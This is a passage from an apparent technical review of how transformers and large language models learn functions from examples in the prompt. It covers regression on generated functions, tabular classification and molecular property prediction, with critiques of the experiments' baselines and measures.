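In an early test by Garg and colleagues, a transformer trained on small neural networks also learned linear functions, but these were unusual members of its training class rather than functions outside it. A small network of this kind can represent a linear function, for instance by computing max(0, x) − max(0, −x), which always equals x. The transformer learned the linear functions about as fast as a neural network fitted to the same examples. Its error was 0.34 with 20 examples, 0.05 with 50 and 0.01 with 100, compared with 0.37, 0.04 and 0.003 for the network. A transformer trained on linear functions had an error of only 0.02 with 20 examples, which suggests that a model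 trained on a wider range of functions needs more examples to identify one.

### Choosing among familiar forms

A transformer trained on several classes of function is a closer analogue of a language model, whose pretraining contains relations of many forms. Wang and colleagues trained one on a mixture of linear functions, sums of squares and small networks, then tested it on four kinds of function that were not in its training data: weighted sums of square roots, sums of cubes, a linear function plus a sum of squares, and networks with a different activation function. On each, it did about as well as the best of three transformers trained on a single class, which was always the one trained on small networks.

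For example, a model trained only on functions of the form y = wx and y = wx² might receive the examples (1, 1) and (2, 8), which follow y = x³.

| Class | Best fit | Squared error on the examples | Prediction for 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| y = wx | w = 3.4 | 7.2 | 10.2 |
| y = wx² | w = 1.94 | 0.94 | 17.5 |

The second class fits much better, so a model that chooses by fit predicts 17.5. That is closer than 10.2 to the correct answer of 27, which neither class contains.

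Wang and colleagues give a formula for how a model trained on several groups of linear functions divides its trust between two of them, α and β:

(weight of α) / (weight of β) = (their ratio in training) × exp(Ψ₁ + Ψ₂).

Ψ₁ is positive when the inputs in the prompt lie closer to those paired with α in training. Ψ₂ concerns the fit, and Wang and colleagues prove that it is not negative when α has the lower error on the examples. The choice therefore depends on how familiar the inputs are as well as on fit. The proof is less general than it looks, because one of its conditions, taken literally, can hold only for functions of a single input. Their numerical tests used three inputs and gave the same pattern. Groups with lower errors received more weight when the inputs were equally familiar, and groups with more familiar inputs received more weight when the errors were nearly equal.

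Transformers are better at choosing between familiar functions than at combining them. Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023), in *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, found that a transformer trained on several classes of function picks the right class when the prompt comes from one of them. According to Wang and colleagues, it struggled with weighted averages of the training functions and with extreme versions of them. This is a serious limitation for science, where a measurement often combines two familiar effects, such as a steady trend and a curved correction.

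Wang and colleagues saw a similar bias towards familiar procedures in the language model Llama 3. The model had to learn from examples to give a word's opposite, or its translation, spelled backwards. It tended instead to reverse the given word, which is a simpler and more common operation than finding the opposite or translation and then reversing it.

### Unfamiliar labels and unfamiliar rules

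Wang and colleagues built an artificial task to test whether a model that handles made-up labels has learned something entirely new, as it seems to have. A hidden linear function sorted each input into a category, and each category had a label from a long list. The label's position in the list was the category number plus an offset that changed from prompt to prompt, so the transformer had to work out the categories from the examples and copy the matching label.

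Three transformers, trained on offsets of 100 to 200, 100 to 1,000 and 100 to 2,000 respectively, were tested on offsets of 3,000 to 3,100, whose labels none had seen in training. Only the transformer trained on the widest range of offsets did well. Training on many labels had taught it to copy labels in general.

Then they replaced the hidden linear function with a sum of squares and kept everything else the same. All three transformers failed, and the most broadly trained one did no better than the others, even though the correct label was almost always in the prompt. To copy the right label, a transformer has to match the query to similar examples, and training on the wrong kind of function gives it the wrong measure of similarity. By analogy, a model may handle a familiar relation reported in a laboratory's own codes but fail on a new relation.

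### Why the findings seem to conflict

Wang and colleagues' results are compatible with those of Raventós and colleagues, although Wang and colleagues present them as a refutation of the earlier conclusion that transformers can go beyond Bayesian inference over their training tasks. Raventós and colleagues drew their test functions from the same normal distribution as the training functions, so the transformers only had to stop relying on the finite list of functions they were trained on. Goddard and colleagues' test functions came from outside the training distribution but were still linear, while Wang and colleagues' were not linear. A transformer can therefore apply a form it was trained on to new weights without being able to produce a new form.

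Goddard and colleagues explain the disagreements similarly, and add that the variety of the training data matters within each kind of shift. They think a transformer may have failed under one shift because its training was too narrow for that shift, and suspect this happened in Ahuja and Lopez-Paz's experiments. But Yadlowsky and colleagues' transformers largely failed even after varied training, which suggests that variety alone does not overcome a change of form.

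*The Illusion of Replacement* (2026), a review of specialised and general models, cites experiments in which transformers trained on least-squares problems failed when the prompts shifted, with errors that tracked the statistical structure of the training data. The review takes this as a sign of memorisation rather than a genuine least-squares algorithm. Ordinary memorisation is hard to reconcile with the results of Goddard and colleagues, whose transformers, when trained on wide enough caps, predicted correctly for functions outside them. A procedure that works for any linear function, but only on inputs and outputs of roughly the size seen in training, would explain both results. Rescaling the data can correct a mismatch in size, but when a relation has an unfamiliar form, such a model can only give its nearest familiar approximation.

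## Language models as predictors of plain numbers

Small transformers trained on generated functions can learn a fitting procedure, but it is still unclear whether a general language model learns one from text. Plain numbers are the clearest test, because the model can't predict them by recalling scientific knowledge.

A typical prompt lists values of an input labelled "Feature 0" with their outputs. An input of −2.06 has an output of −81.93, an input of −0.64 has an output of −25.33, and the output for 1.62 is blank. The output is about 39.8 times the input, so the missing output is about 64.5.

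### Early results

*From Words to Numbers* (Vacareanu, Negru and colleagues, 2024) used this format to test 12 language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. For each kind of function, it generated 100 random datasets, each with 50 examples and one query, and ran standard statistical methods with default settings on the same data. The table shows average absolute errors on linear functions of three inputs, only one of which affected the output. Gradient boosting is the method behind XGBoost.

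| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.12 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.14 |
| GPT-4 | 2.26 |
| Gradient boosting | 2.58 |
| Random forest | 5.32 |

Both tree methods approximate a straight line with a series of steps, so beating them on linear data is a modest achievement. Claude 3 Opus nearly matching linear regression is more impressive, but its ranking dropped when more of the inputs affected the output. Both tree methods beat it on functions where three of the ten inputs affected the output.

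Curved functions gave the language models their best results. One function that Vacareanu and colleagues invented for the purpose was

y = x + 10 sin(5πx/100) + 10 cos(6πx/100),

for x between 0 and 100. Eight of the ten best methods on it were language models. Across ten non-linear datasets, Claude 3 Opus had the best average rank of all the methods. It did much worse on the two datasets that came from neural networks with random weights, where its average rank was 17, against 8.5 for gradient boosting and 10 for plain linear regression. Functions of that sort have no compact formula, which may be why the models struggled with them.

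Vacareanu and colleagues also checked whether the language models were just averaging the outputs of similar examples. They compared the models with 70 versions of nearest-neighbour prediction, and the nine best predictors were all language models on all but one of the datasets in that comparison.

### Separating memory from learning

Nafar, Venable and Kordjamshidi (2024), in *Learning vs Retrieval*, doubted that these tests had ruled out memorisation. Some of the functions were well-known benchmarks, and they pointed out that the wavy function above is close to a straight line. The objection about the wavy function is weak, because the waves move the output by up to 13 units on a scale of about 100, and several language models beat linear regression on that function.

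Their own experiments used real data on graduate admissions in India, insurance costs in the United States and used-car prices. They gave 10, 30 or 100 examples to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3, with up to three inputs per case. One version of the prompt named the inputs and the output, and another called them "Feature 1" and "Output". A third version kept the real names but replaced the example outputs with random numbers.

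Examples with random outputs gave the worst predictions, and adding more of them made the predictions worse. The models were therefore using the outputs, contrary to what Min and colleagues had concluded from classification tasks. Real names helped most when there were few examples. With 10 examples and real names, the models generally beat ridge regression and random forests, but with 100 examples the names made little difference. For the Indian admissions data, names hardly helped with any number of examples, probably because the models had little knowledge of the subject.

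Nafar and colleagues also noticed that, when the variables were unnamed, extra inputs improved predictions of insurance costs and car prices by amounts that did not match how informative those inputs were. They suspect that the models recognised some of the numbers themselves, which would not affect tests on freshly generated functions.

### Functions from a Gaussian process

A Gaussian process can generate random functions as well as fit them. The analyst chooses a kernel, which is a formula for how closely the outputs at two inputs are correlated, depending on the distance d between the inputs. Two common kernels, in their simplest form, are

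- Matérn ½: exp(−d);
- squared exponential: exp(−d²/2).

For inputs 0.1 apart, the Matérn ½ kernel gives a correlation of 0.905 and the squared exponential kernel gives 0.995. Functions from the squared exponential kernel are therefore smooth, while those from Matérn ½ are jagged, like a chart of share prices. Increasing a setting called the length scale stretches either kind of function sideways, so that outputs change more slowly.

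Akata, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models*, drew functions of one to four inputs from both kernels, with length scales of 1 and 8. They showed up to 49 examples to three versions of the open model Qwen-3, with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. They compared the models with Gaussian process regression using the kernel that generated the data, which is close to the best possible predictor, and with the expected error from copying the nearest example.

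The Qwen models' errors stayed well below those of the nearest-neighbour method and approached those of the Gaussian process as the number of examples grew. The two larger models performed about equally well, and both did better than the smallest. Akata and colleagues found no noticeable difference between functions of one input and functions of four.

Beating the nearest-neighbour predictor is easier than it sounds. Akata and colleagues report a variance of 0.001 both for the functions and for the random noise added to the outputs, and they measured errors against the noisy outputs. With these settings, always predicting 0, the average output, gives an average error of 0.036, and even a predictor that knows the function exactly has an error of 0.025. Copying the nearest example gives an average error of at least 0.036, however close the example is, because the copy includes the example's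 noise. A model that had learned only the average output would therefore beat it.

Approaching the Gaussian process is stronger evidence, at least for smooth functions of one input, which 49 examples determine well. With four inputs, each between 0 and 29, the nearest of 49 examples is typically at least about seven units away. At a length scale of 1, outputs at points that far apart are almost unrelated, so even the ideal predictor predicts values close to 0. This may partly explain why the number of inputs seemed not to matter.

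Other model families did worse. Among the Llama models, only the 70-billion-parameter version sometimes beat the nearest-neighbour figure, and the errors of a 3-billion version were far larger than the outputs. The Gemma models did fairly well, but the two Mistral models did very poorly, especially the larger one. If ordinary pretraining on text does teach models a regression procedure, it does so unevenly across models.

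### What the models expect a function to look like

Akata and colleagues also tried to identify the prior behind the models' answers. Given some examples, a Gaussian process predicts a bell curve of possible values for the next output. They took the logarithm of the curve's height at the language model's answer and compared the averages across kernels. For functions of one input, every model's answers were most probable under the Matérn ½ kernel, which favours jagged functions, and least probable under the squared exponential, which favours smooth ones. Such a prior would be odd for a scientific assistant, since people tend to expect smooth functions.

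The measure tends to favour jagged kernels whenever the model's answer is imprecise, a flaw that Akata and colleagues describe themselves. Suppose two kernels both predict 0, one with a standard deviation of 0.1 and the other with 0.5, and the model answers 0.5. The narrow curve has a height of 0.000015 at that point and the wide curve has a height of 0.48, so the kernel with the wide curve scores higher even though both made the same prediction. Jagged kernels give wide curves because they allow the output to change a lot between neighbouring examples.

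To see how serious this was, Akata and colleagues scored the predictions of a Gaussian process that used the squared exponential kernel on smooth functions. These predictions were also more probable under Matérn ½, so the measure could not identify a predictor whose kernel was known. They then widened all the curves by a common amount, estimated from the data. After this correction, smooth kernels fitted the language models' answers better in some cases, but the preference for short length scales within the squared exponential kernel remained. The evidence therefore supports a bias in the models towards functions that change quickly with the input, but not towards jagged functions.

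The models may also be biased towards increasing functions. Akata and colleagues cite an experiment by Coda-Forno and colleagues (2023) in which GPT-3 favoured functions whose outputs increase with the input. All the weights in the linear functions of Vacareanu and colleagues lay between 0 and 100, so a model with this bias would have predicted the direction of every effect correctly without any examples.

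Further training can change these expectations. Akata and colleagues used low-rank adaptation to train Qwen models on smooth functions of one input, either by supervised training on the correct outputs or by reinforcement learning that rewarded answers close to them. Both methods brought the 8-billion-parameter model's errors on new smooth functions closer to those of the Gaussian process. The next table shows the log probability of its answers under the smooth kernel used in training, after 2,000 training steps. Values closer to zero mean a better match.

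| Test functions | Before training | Supervised training | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth | −6,390 | −3,830 | −3,990 |
| Jagged | −5,030 | −5,980 | −3,780 |

Supervised training improved the match on smooth functions and worsened it on jagged ones. Reinforcement learning improved it on both, which Akata and colleagues took as a sign that it teaches something more general. The two methods clearly gave different results, but both were scored with the same flawed measure.

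### Tables with many columns

Scientific datasets often have far more than four inputs. In *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6 on tables with up to 60 input columns. The tasks were classification, such as using sonar readings to tell a rock from a metal cylinder, so the model chose labels rather than estimating quantities. Each request contained all the labelled examples and test rows, and Claude had to answer in one pass, without tools. Garnelo works at Fundamental Technologies, which develops prediction models for tables, and the two researchers cite their own model as an alternative to language models.

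They began with 17 public datasets and two artificial ones and ran a memorisation probe to find those Claude already knew. The probe removes every example of one class and asks for the labels of the removed rows. For the iris dataset, which has three species of flower, it shows examples of two species and tests on the third. A method that learns only from the examples cannot give the missing label, so it scores zero, as all eight standard methods did. Claude was almost perfect on iris and on a breast cancer dataset, and labelled many of the wines and banknotes correctly.

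Garnelo and Czarnecki conclude that Claude had memorised these four datasets. But a model could also infer that the test rows belong to an unseen class because they look unlike all the examples. The instructions for the main experiments state that labels count up from 0, which would make the missing label easy to guess, and these four datasets have fairly distinct classes. Excluding them was still the cautious choice. Garnelo and Czarnecki also dropped four datasets on which no standard method beat always answering the most common class, which left 11.

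Claude's average score on these tables was 0.42, on a scale where 0 is the score for always choosing the most common class and 1 is the score of the best standard method. Garnelo and Czarnecki tested four common explanations for such poor results and rejected all of them.

| Proposed explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The classes overlap | Shift one class away from the other until they separate | Claude improved only slightly, while the standard methods succeeded |
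| Plain text hides the columns of a table | Add a column that contains the correct answer, among up to 60 columns | Claude found and copied it almost perfectly |
| Long decimals are hard to read | Round to one, four or eight decimal places | No effect |
| Each request has too many test rows | Send all the test rows together, or in halves or quarters | Scores of 0.42, 0.41 and 0.41 |

The remaining explanation was the number of columns, which Garnelo and Czarnecki tested by random projection. This method replaces the original columns with fewer or more new ones, each a randomly weighted sum of the originals. For example, if a row has the inputs 1 and 2, a new column with weights 0.3 and 0.8 contains 0.3 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 1.9, and another with weights 0.9 and 0.1 contains 1.1.

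They first projected the 11 tables down to one, two, four and more columns, up to the original number. Fewer columns preserve less information, so a good method should improve as columns are added. All eight standard methods improved or stayed level. Claude's score fell by 0.009 per added column on average, and with about 16 or more columns it did no better on most datasets than always choosing the most common class.

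They then expanded 20 artificial two-input tasks to as many as 64 columns without adding or removing information. The standard methods again held steady or improved, while Claude's accuracy dropped quickly. Together with the copying test, this suggests that Claude can find one relevant column in a wide table but has trouble combining many columns that each carry part of the answer.

### What the predictions resemble

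Garnelo and Czarnecki also compared Claude's individual answers with those of 252 versions of standard methods. For the two-input tasks, they gave Claude 60 labelled points and had it label a grid of 400 others ten times. They then took the most frequent label for each grid point. A Gaussian process with a Matérn kernel agreed with Claude on 91.6% of the grid, and copying the nearest example's label agreed on 91.0%. Most disagreements were near class boundaries. In a smaller check with the open model Qwen3-235B, the closest matches were also distance-based methods.

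On the larger tables, the 30 methods that best matched Claude each agreed with it on between 64.0% and 64.8% of the answers. Garnelo and Czarnecki tried to improve the match by replacing some of each method's answers with the most common class, more often for wider tables. This raised agreement by at most 0.64 percentage points. They conclude that Claude does not behave like a standard method that increasingly falls back on the most common class as columns are added.

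Some of the gap between the two figures may come from inconsistency in Claude's answers, which were sampled randomly. The comparison on larger tables used single answers, without the majority vote that smoothed the results for two inputs. Garnelo and Czarnecki do not report how often Claude gave the same answer to a repeated request, a rate that would limit how well any method could match its answers.

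### Few inputs and many

Akata and colleagues report success and Garnelo and Czarnecki report failure, but their experiments barely overlap. The first set covers estimating a number from one to four inputs, while the second mostly covers classification with many more. On the 11 tables, a fall of 0.009 per column totals less than 0.03 between one column and four, so a study limited to four inputs could easily miss it. For two inputs, the findings are similar. A Matérn kernel of intermediate smoothness best matched Claude's answers, and it also best matched the Qwen models before the correction for wide curves.

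*Variable names provide priors* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a result that is harder to reconcile. Ma and colleagues tested five models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, on 20 scientific tables with 4 to 30 inputs and a numerical output. Six of the tables appeared after all the models' training cutoffs. In one version of the prompt, they removed the names of the inputs and the output.

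Without names, the models did about as well as the best standard methods when they had five or ten examples. This was not hard to do, since the median R² at five examples was about 0. By 100 examples it was a little over 0.8, whereas Garnelo and Czarnecki saw a collapse. Part of the reason may be that Ma and colleagues used tables they describe as having relatively few inputs.

Other differences between the experiments could contribute. In a real table, a few columns may carry most of the information, whereas random projection spreads it across all of them. Ma and colleagues asked for one prediction at a time. Garnelo and Czarnecki's smallest batches were a quarter of the test rows, so their test does not show how Claude would do with a single row. Real measurements also keep their usual ranges when the names are removed, and a model may recognise some of them. Neither study separates the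 effects of these differences.

Even so, from 25 examples onwards the predictions made without names were worse than those of TabPFN, a tabular foundation model. TabPFN is a transformer that, like the small transformers of Garg and colleagues, was trained on generated problems, in this case a large number of artificial tables. It predicts from a new table in one pass, with its weights unchanged. Since transformers can learn to do this task well, TabPFN's lead suggests that the weakness of language models lies in their pretraining and in how they process numbers.

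More recent language models have not closed the gap in classification. *Typed Decision Models on Tabular Data* (Zhang, Ye and Zha, 2026) tested GPT-6 Luna, Qwen3.8-27B and five other models on ten datasets and gave them descriptions of the columns, which makes the task easier than with bare numbers. With about 64 or more labelled rows, a newer version of TabPFN and ordinary methods trained on the same rows matched or beat every language model.

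In the same experiments, the models' answers depended on how the data were presented. Writing the row as a list, as sentences or in another format changed 12–21% of each model's classifications, and shuffling or reversing the columns changed 15–23%. Overall accuracy often hardly changed, because the changed answers were mostly borderline cases. Least squares gives the same prediction whatever the order of the columns. A laboratory that relied on a language model for decisions about individual samples could get different answers from the same data if it changed the layout of its spreadsheet.

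### Longer reasoning and code

Most of these tests required an immediate answer. A model that reasons at length could do the arithmetic step by step, but the evidence that this helps is thin. Vacareanu and colleagues describe a case in which Claude 3 Opus explained its prediction for the wavy function. The explanation described fitting a line with a slope of 0.91 and an intercept of 12.2, and the model answered 40.69. The line that best fits the data has a slope of 0.97 and an intercept of 2.94, and the correct answer was 30.86. When told to give only a number, the same model answered 30.91. This is a single case with an old model, but it shows that a written calculation can be less accurate than an answer without one.

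Garnelo and Czarnecki found a similar mismatch in Claude Opus 4.6. They had it explain the rule behind its labels on the 20 tasks with two inputs. In six tasks both the labels and the stated rule matched the data, in four only the labels did, and in ten neither did. A model's stated rule is therefore not reliable evidence of how it made a prediction.

Ma and colleagues turned on extended reasoning for all five of their models and saw no substantial gain in accuracy, but they tested it only with five examples and a modest limit on reasoning length. Five examples cannot determine a rule with up to 30 inputs, however carefully a model calculates. Reasoning might help more with 50 examples of a simple function.

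A language model that can run Python can call a least-squares routine or train a random forest, and the prediction then comes from that method. Testing a model with access to code therefore measures whether it chooses a suitable method and uses it correctly. Garnelo and Czarnecki ruled out tools because they wanted to study the model alone. A scientist who only wants a good prediction has no reason to rule them out.

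With or without code, a language model can draw on what it knows about the variables. When Ma and colleagues restored the correct variable names, the median R² with five examples rose from about 0 to 0.35, while the best standard methods scored −0.08. Attaching the same names to the wrong columns removed nearly all of the gain. With 100 examples, the correct names added only 0.04.

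## Predicting molecular properties from examples

Chemists usually give a language model a molecule as text rather than as a row of numbers, and pretraining data includes a great deal of text about molecules. A correct answer can therefore come from the examples in the prompt, from chemistry the model learned in pretraining, or from a feature of the text that happens to reveal the answer.

### Molecules written as text

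Most of these experiments represent molecules in SMILES (simplified molecular input line entry system), a notation that lists a molecule's atoms in a line of text. Letters stand for atoms, parentheses enclose branches, and matching digits mark the two atoms that bond to close a ring. Ethanol is CCO, and cyclohexane, a ring of six carbon atoms, is C1CCCCC1. The strings usually omit hydrogen atoms, because readers can infer their number from the bonds each atom forms, four for carbon and two for oxygen.

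The same molecule can be written as several valid text strings. Butanol, for example, is CCCCO, OCCCC or C(CCC)O, depending on which atom the writer starts with. Alampara, Aneesh and colleagues (2026), in *General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences*, describe a predictive model whose results improved by at least 10% when its developer averaged its predictions for several strings of the same compound.

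Some properties follow almost directly from the string. Molecular weight is the sum of the atoms' weights, so each extra C in a chain adds one carbon and two hydrogens, or 12.011 + 2 × 1.008 ≈ 14.03. The table shows this for four alcohols and includes the squared weight as an example of a transformed target. The steps come from unrounded values.

| Molecule | SMILES | Weight | Step | Weight squared | Step |
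|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethanol | CCO | 46.07 | | 2,122 | |
| Propanol | CCCO | 60.10 | 14.03 | 3,612 | 1,489 |
| Butanol | CCCCO | 74.12 | 14.03 | 5,494 | 1,883 |
| Pentanol | CCCCCO | 88.15 | 14.03 | 7,770 | 2,276 |

Given the first three weights, a model can find the fourth by counting Cs and adding 14.03 for each extra one. A model that has learned the atomic weights needs no examples. Adding a fixed amount doesn't work for the squares, because the differences between them grow. A straight line fitted to the first three squares predicts about 7,115 for pentanol, which is 8% too low. To reach 7,770, the model has to fit a curve or identify 5,494 as the square of butanol's weight.

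### Transformed targets

Joe, Song and Chang designed their 56 tasks to remove such cues. In *Evaluating In-Context Learning in Large Language Models for Molecular Property Regression*, they report that seven language models predicted plain molecular weight almost perfectly but did worse when it was transformed non-linearly. Standard machine-learning methods were less affected and overtook the language models.

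Joe and colleagues attribute the near-perfect scores to shortcuts, and Busch and colleagues give counting tokens as an example. Adding up the atoms is also the correct way to calculate molecular weight, so the answers are valid. But they are poor evidence that a model could learn from examples how structure determines a property such as toxicity, which can't be calculated with a simple sum over letters.

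Joe and colleagues also looked for features of a task that predict whether a language model or a standard method will do better on it. Two kinds were informative: the distribution of the values, and the structure–activity landscape index, or SALI. For a pair of molecules, the usual definition of the index is

SALI = |difference in the property| / (1 − similarity),

where similarity runs from 0 to 1. If two molecules differ by 2 units in some property, the index is 4 when their similarity is 0.5 and 20 when it is 0.9. High values mark places where a small change in structure causes a large change in the property, and prediction from similar molecules tends to fail there.

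Transforming a property can raise the index even though the molecules stay the same. In the earlier sine example, the solubilities of pentanol and hexanol, on a scale from 0 to 100, are 5 apart before the transformation and 30 apart after it, so their index is six times as high. A transformed property can therefore be harder to predict for any method that relies on similar molecules, pretrained or not.

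### What nine models knew without examples

Busch and colleagues tested three sizes each of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5, all released in 2025. Two of the three older datasets mentioned earlier contain laboratory measurements. The third, QM7, contains calculated atomisation energies (the energy needed to separate a molecule into its atoms). The table gives the median correlation between predictions and true values when the prompt contained no examples.

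| Property | Compounds | Median correlation, no examples |
|---|---|---|
| Solubility in water | 1,128 | 0.78 |
| Lipophilicity | 4,200 | 0.39 |
| Atomisation energy | 6,834 | 0.01 |

The solubility prompt named the dataset and told the model that it knew it very well, which invited recall of memorised values. Recall seems to have contributed little, since the digit test described earlier gave little sign that the models had memorised these datasets. The models evidently captured roughly which structures make a molecule soluble, but were worse at capturing what makes it lipophilic. For atomisation energy, many answers had the wrong sign or were around 100, whereas the true values lie between about −500 and −2,500.

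Errors of scale like these don't affect correlation. The models' predictions for the 2025 antiviral data ranked the compounds better than chance, but their R² was negative, which means that predicting the average for every compound would have been more accurate. All the correlations below have the same limitation.

### Sixty examples and a thousand

Adding 60 randomly chosen examples lowered the correlation in 19 of the 27 combinations of model and dataset.

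| Change in the number of examples | Direction of the effect | Average change in correlation |
|---|---|---|
| From 0 to 60 | Worse in 19 of 27 cases | −0.039 |
| From 60 to 1,000 | Better in 21 of 27 cases | +0.114 |
| From 0 to 1,000 | Better in 17 of 27 cases | +0.075 |

The gains from 1,000 examples came mainly from atomisation energy, which most of the models could barely predict at the start. Eight of the nine models improved on it, by 0.29 on average, but only two improved on lipophilicity. The largest model in each family improved in eight of its nine cases, whereas Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite often got worse.

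Busch and colleagues attribute the dip at 60 examples to a conflict between prior knowledge and data, with enough examples to disturb a model's prior knowledge but too few to correct it. But the prompt also changed when examples were added. Without examples, it required the model to give a number immediately. With examples, it told the model to find similar molecules, rank them and predict a weighted average of their values. Suppose a model would correctly estimate a compound's log solubility as −5, but the closest of the 60 molecules have values of −3 and −3.5. A model that follows the instructions will answer about −3.25. In Busch and colleagues' separate tests with boiling points, the same instructions markedly reduced the number of values that the models recalled.

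The dip may therefore be partly due to the instruction to average, and using the same instructions in both conditions would show whether it is. The statistical evidence is also weaker than it looks. If each case were an independent coin toss, 19 or more declines in 27 would occur 2.6% of the time, but the cases aren't independent because they share three datasets and nine models. The tests with and without examples also used different numbers of molecules, 150 and 1,000 respectively.

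Simple methods worked with fewer than a thousand molecules. Busch and colleagues fitted ridge regression to the number of atoms of each element in a molecule and reached a correlation of 0.84 for solubility with 60 examples. Ridge regression on counts of the characters in the SMILES string reached 0.88 for atomisation energy.

### What blinding removed

Busch and colleagues then tested their six levels of blinding with 1,000 examples in the prompt. The next table shows four of these levels for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the nine models, and two simple baselines given the same 1,000 examples. The nearest-neighbour baseline describes each molecule by the small fragments it contains. It measures the similarity of two molecules as the number of fragments they share divided by the number found in either. Its figures use the number of neighbours that worked best on each dataset.

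| Predictor | Solubility | Lipophilicity | Atomisation energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, nothing hidden | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Gemini, property's name hidden | 0.96 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Gemini, values inverted and rescaled | 0.96 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| Gemini, fully blinded | 0.92 | 0.35 | 0.71 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.81 | 0.49 | 0.67 |
| Ridge regression on character counts | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.90 |

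Blinding affected the three properties differently. Gemini predicted solubility almost as well under full blinding as with nothing hidden. For lipophilicity, blinding halved the correlation and took Gemini from well above both baselines to below them. Eight of the nine models lost accuracy on this property under full blinding. Blinding did not reduce accuracy on atomisation energy, presumably because the models had little useful knowledge of it, but ridge regression did far better than Gemini at every level of blinding.

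No fully blinded model clearly beat ridge regression on character counts for any of the three properties. Disguising the strings doesn't change these counts. Butanol written as QQQQZ still has four of one character and one of another. In the earlier example, where log solubilities run from −10 to 2, the inverted and rescaled values are 16.7 for butanol, 21.7 for pentanol and 26.7 for hexanol, so each additional Q adds 5. A model can therefore do well on blinded solubility by learning how much each character contributes, without using any chemistry. This counts as learning from examples, and the disguise makes recall an unlikely explanation, but the relation is simple and ridge regression finds it with much less compute.

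Gemini beat the baselines only when it could recognise the molecules and the property. Its advantage was largest for lipophilicity, at 0.72 against 0.49. This shows that pretrained knowledge combines well with examples when the property is familiar, but it is no reason to expect the same advantage on a property that nobody has written about. Even with full information, the models did not surpass published results from neural networks built for molecules.

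Hiding information can also help. The correlation of Gemini 2.5 Flash on atomisation energy rose from 0.06 with nothing hidden to 0.44 under full blinding. Busch and colleagues suggest that blinding stopped the model from using misleading knowledge. A simpler explanation, at least as plausible, is that rescaled values between 0 and 100 are easier for a language model to process than the original values, such as −1,843. Using a vague name and rescaling the values, with the SMILES strings left intact, already gave a gain of 0.37. GPT-5 also did much worse on the original energies than on the rescaled ones. Rescaling is easy and can be reversed exactly, so a chemist has little reason not to try it.

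Busch and colleagues used only 150 test molecules, so their bootstrap intervals are wide. The median width is 0.26, so differences of a few hundredths mean little. Gemini's drop on lipophilicity is well outside this range of error, with intervals of 0.62 to 0.81 when nothing is hidden and 0.22 to 0.48 under full blinding.

### Why a sine curve did less damage

Inverting and rescaling keeps the molecules in order, and a strong model can undo both changes after seeing a few familiar values. Busch and colleagues therefore repeated the solubility test with the sine transformation described earlier, using the largest model from each family and 1,000 examples.

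| Predictor | Rescaled, name given | Rescaled, fully blinded | Sine, name given | Sine, fully blinded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

The true solubilities have an absolute correlation of only about 0.19 with the sine values, so a model that merely recalled solubilities would have scored far lower. A model could also have recalled them and worked out the curve from the examples, but this is hard when the strings are disguised. The fully blinded scores were only 0.03 to 0.07 below those with the property named, so the models must have learned much of the transformed relation from the prompt.

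The models in this test deteriorated under non-linear transformations, as did the language models that Joe and colleagues tested, so the two findings conflict less than they seem to. When the property was named, the correlation between Gemini's predictions and the true values fell from 0.96 to 0.73. The share of the variation in the true values that a straight-line fit to the predictions explains (the squared correlation) therefore fell from 92% to 53%. Busch and colleagues regard this as a success because the models still did much better than the nearest-neighbour method.

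The two groups also used different baselines. Joe and colleagues found that standard methods overtook the language models, whereas the sine test included only a nearest-neighbour baseline. Ridge regression on character counts, the strongest baseline on blinded solubility, cannot fit a target that rises and falls. A Gaussian process or a random forest could, and either might have matched GPT-5 on the sine test.

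The number of examples probably explains part of the difference. According to Busch and colleagues, Joe and colleagues used orders of magnitude fewer. The sine curve turns four times between the lowest and highest solubility, so it has five rising or falling stretches, with the outer two half as long as the others. If 1,000 examples were spread evenly over the range, each outer stretch would have 125 and each of the others 250. With ten examples, each stretch would have only one to three. With so few noisy points, a model would have trouble finding the sine curve unless it already favoured one.

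Molecular weight is easier for a language model to predict than solubility, because the model can calculate it exactly from what it already knows. Its score on the untransformed weights therefore starts near perfect, and a transformation can only lower it. A crossover on molecular weight would be unsurprising, since the transformation removes an advantage that the standard methods never had. Squaring the weights also preserves their order, and a method that averages similar molecules would still average the same ones.

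### Unfamiliar or merely harder

Accuracy may drop after a transformation because the pairing of molecules with values is unlike anything in the pretraining data, or because the new function is harder to learn. A method without pretraining can help separate these causes, because the first does not apply to it.

Inverting and rescaling the values does not change the nearest-neighbour method's correlation, so any drop in a language model's correlation must come from how it handles the unfamiliar numbers. Gemini's drop from 0.72 to 0.57 on lipophilicity, with only the values changed, might be an example, although the intervals overlap. The sine transformation makes the task harder for all the methods, lowering the correlation by 0.32 for the nearest-neighbour method and by 0.17 to 0.23 for the language models in eight of nine comparisons. The added difficulty alone can explain the language models'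 drop, without any further effect from unfamiliar numbers.

The findings of Joe and colleagues point the other way, since the standard methods were more robust than the language models, which is consistent with the models having relied on familiar values. But a transformed target isn't necessarily out of distribution for a model that can identify the transformation and apply it to what it knows, as Gemini did with many rescaled boiling points. "Functional out-of-distribution" describes how an experimenter built a task, and we cannot tell from an accuracy score alone whether the task was also unfamiliar to a particular model.

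### Kinds of molecule missing from the training

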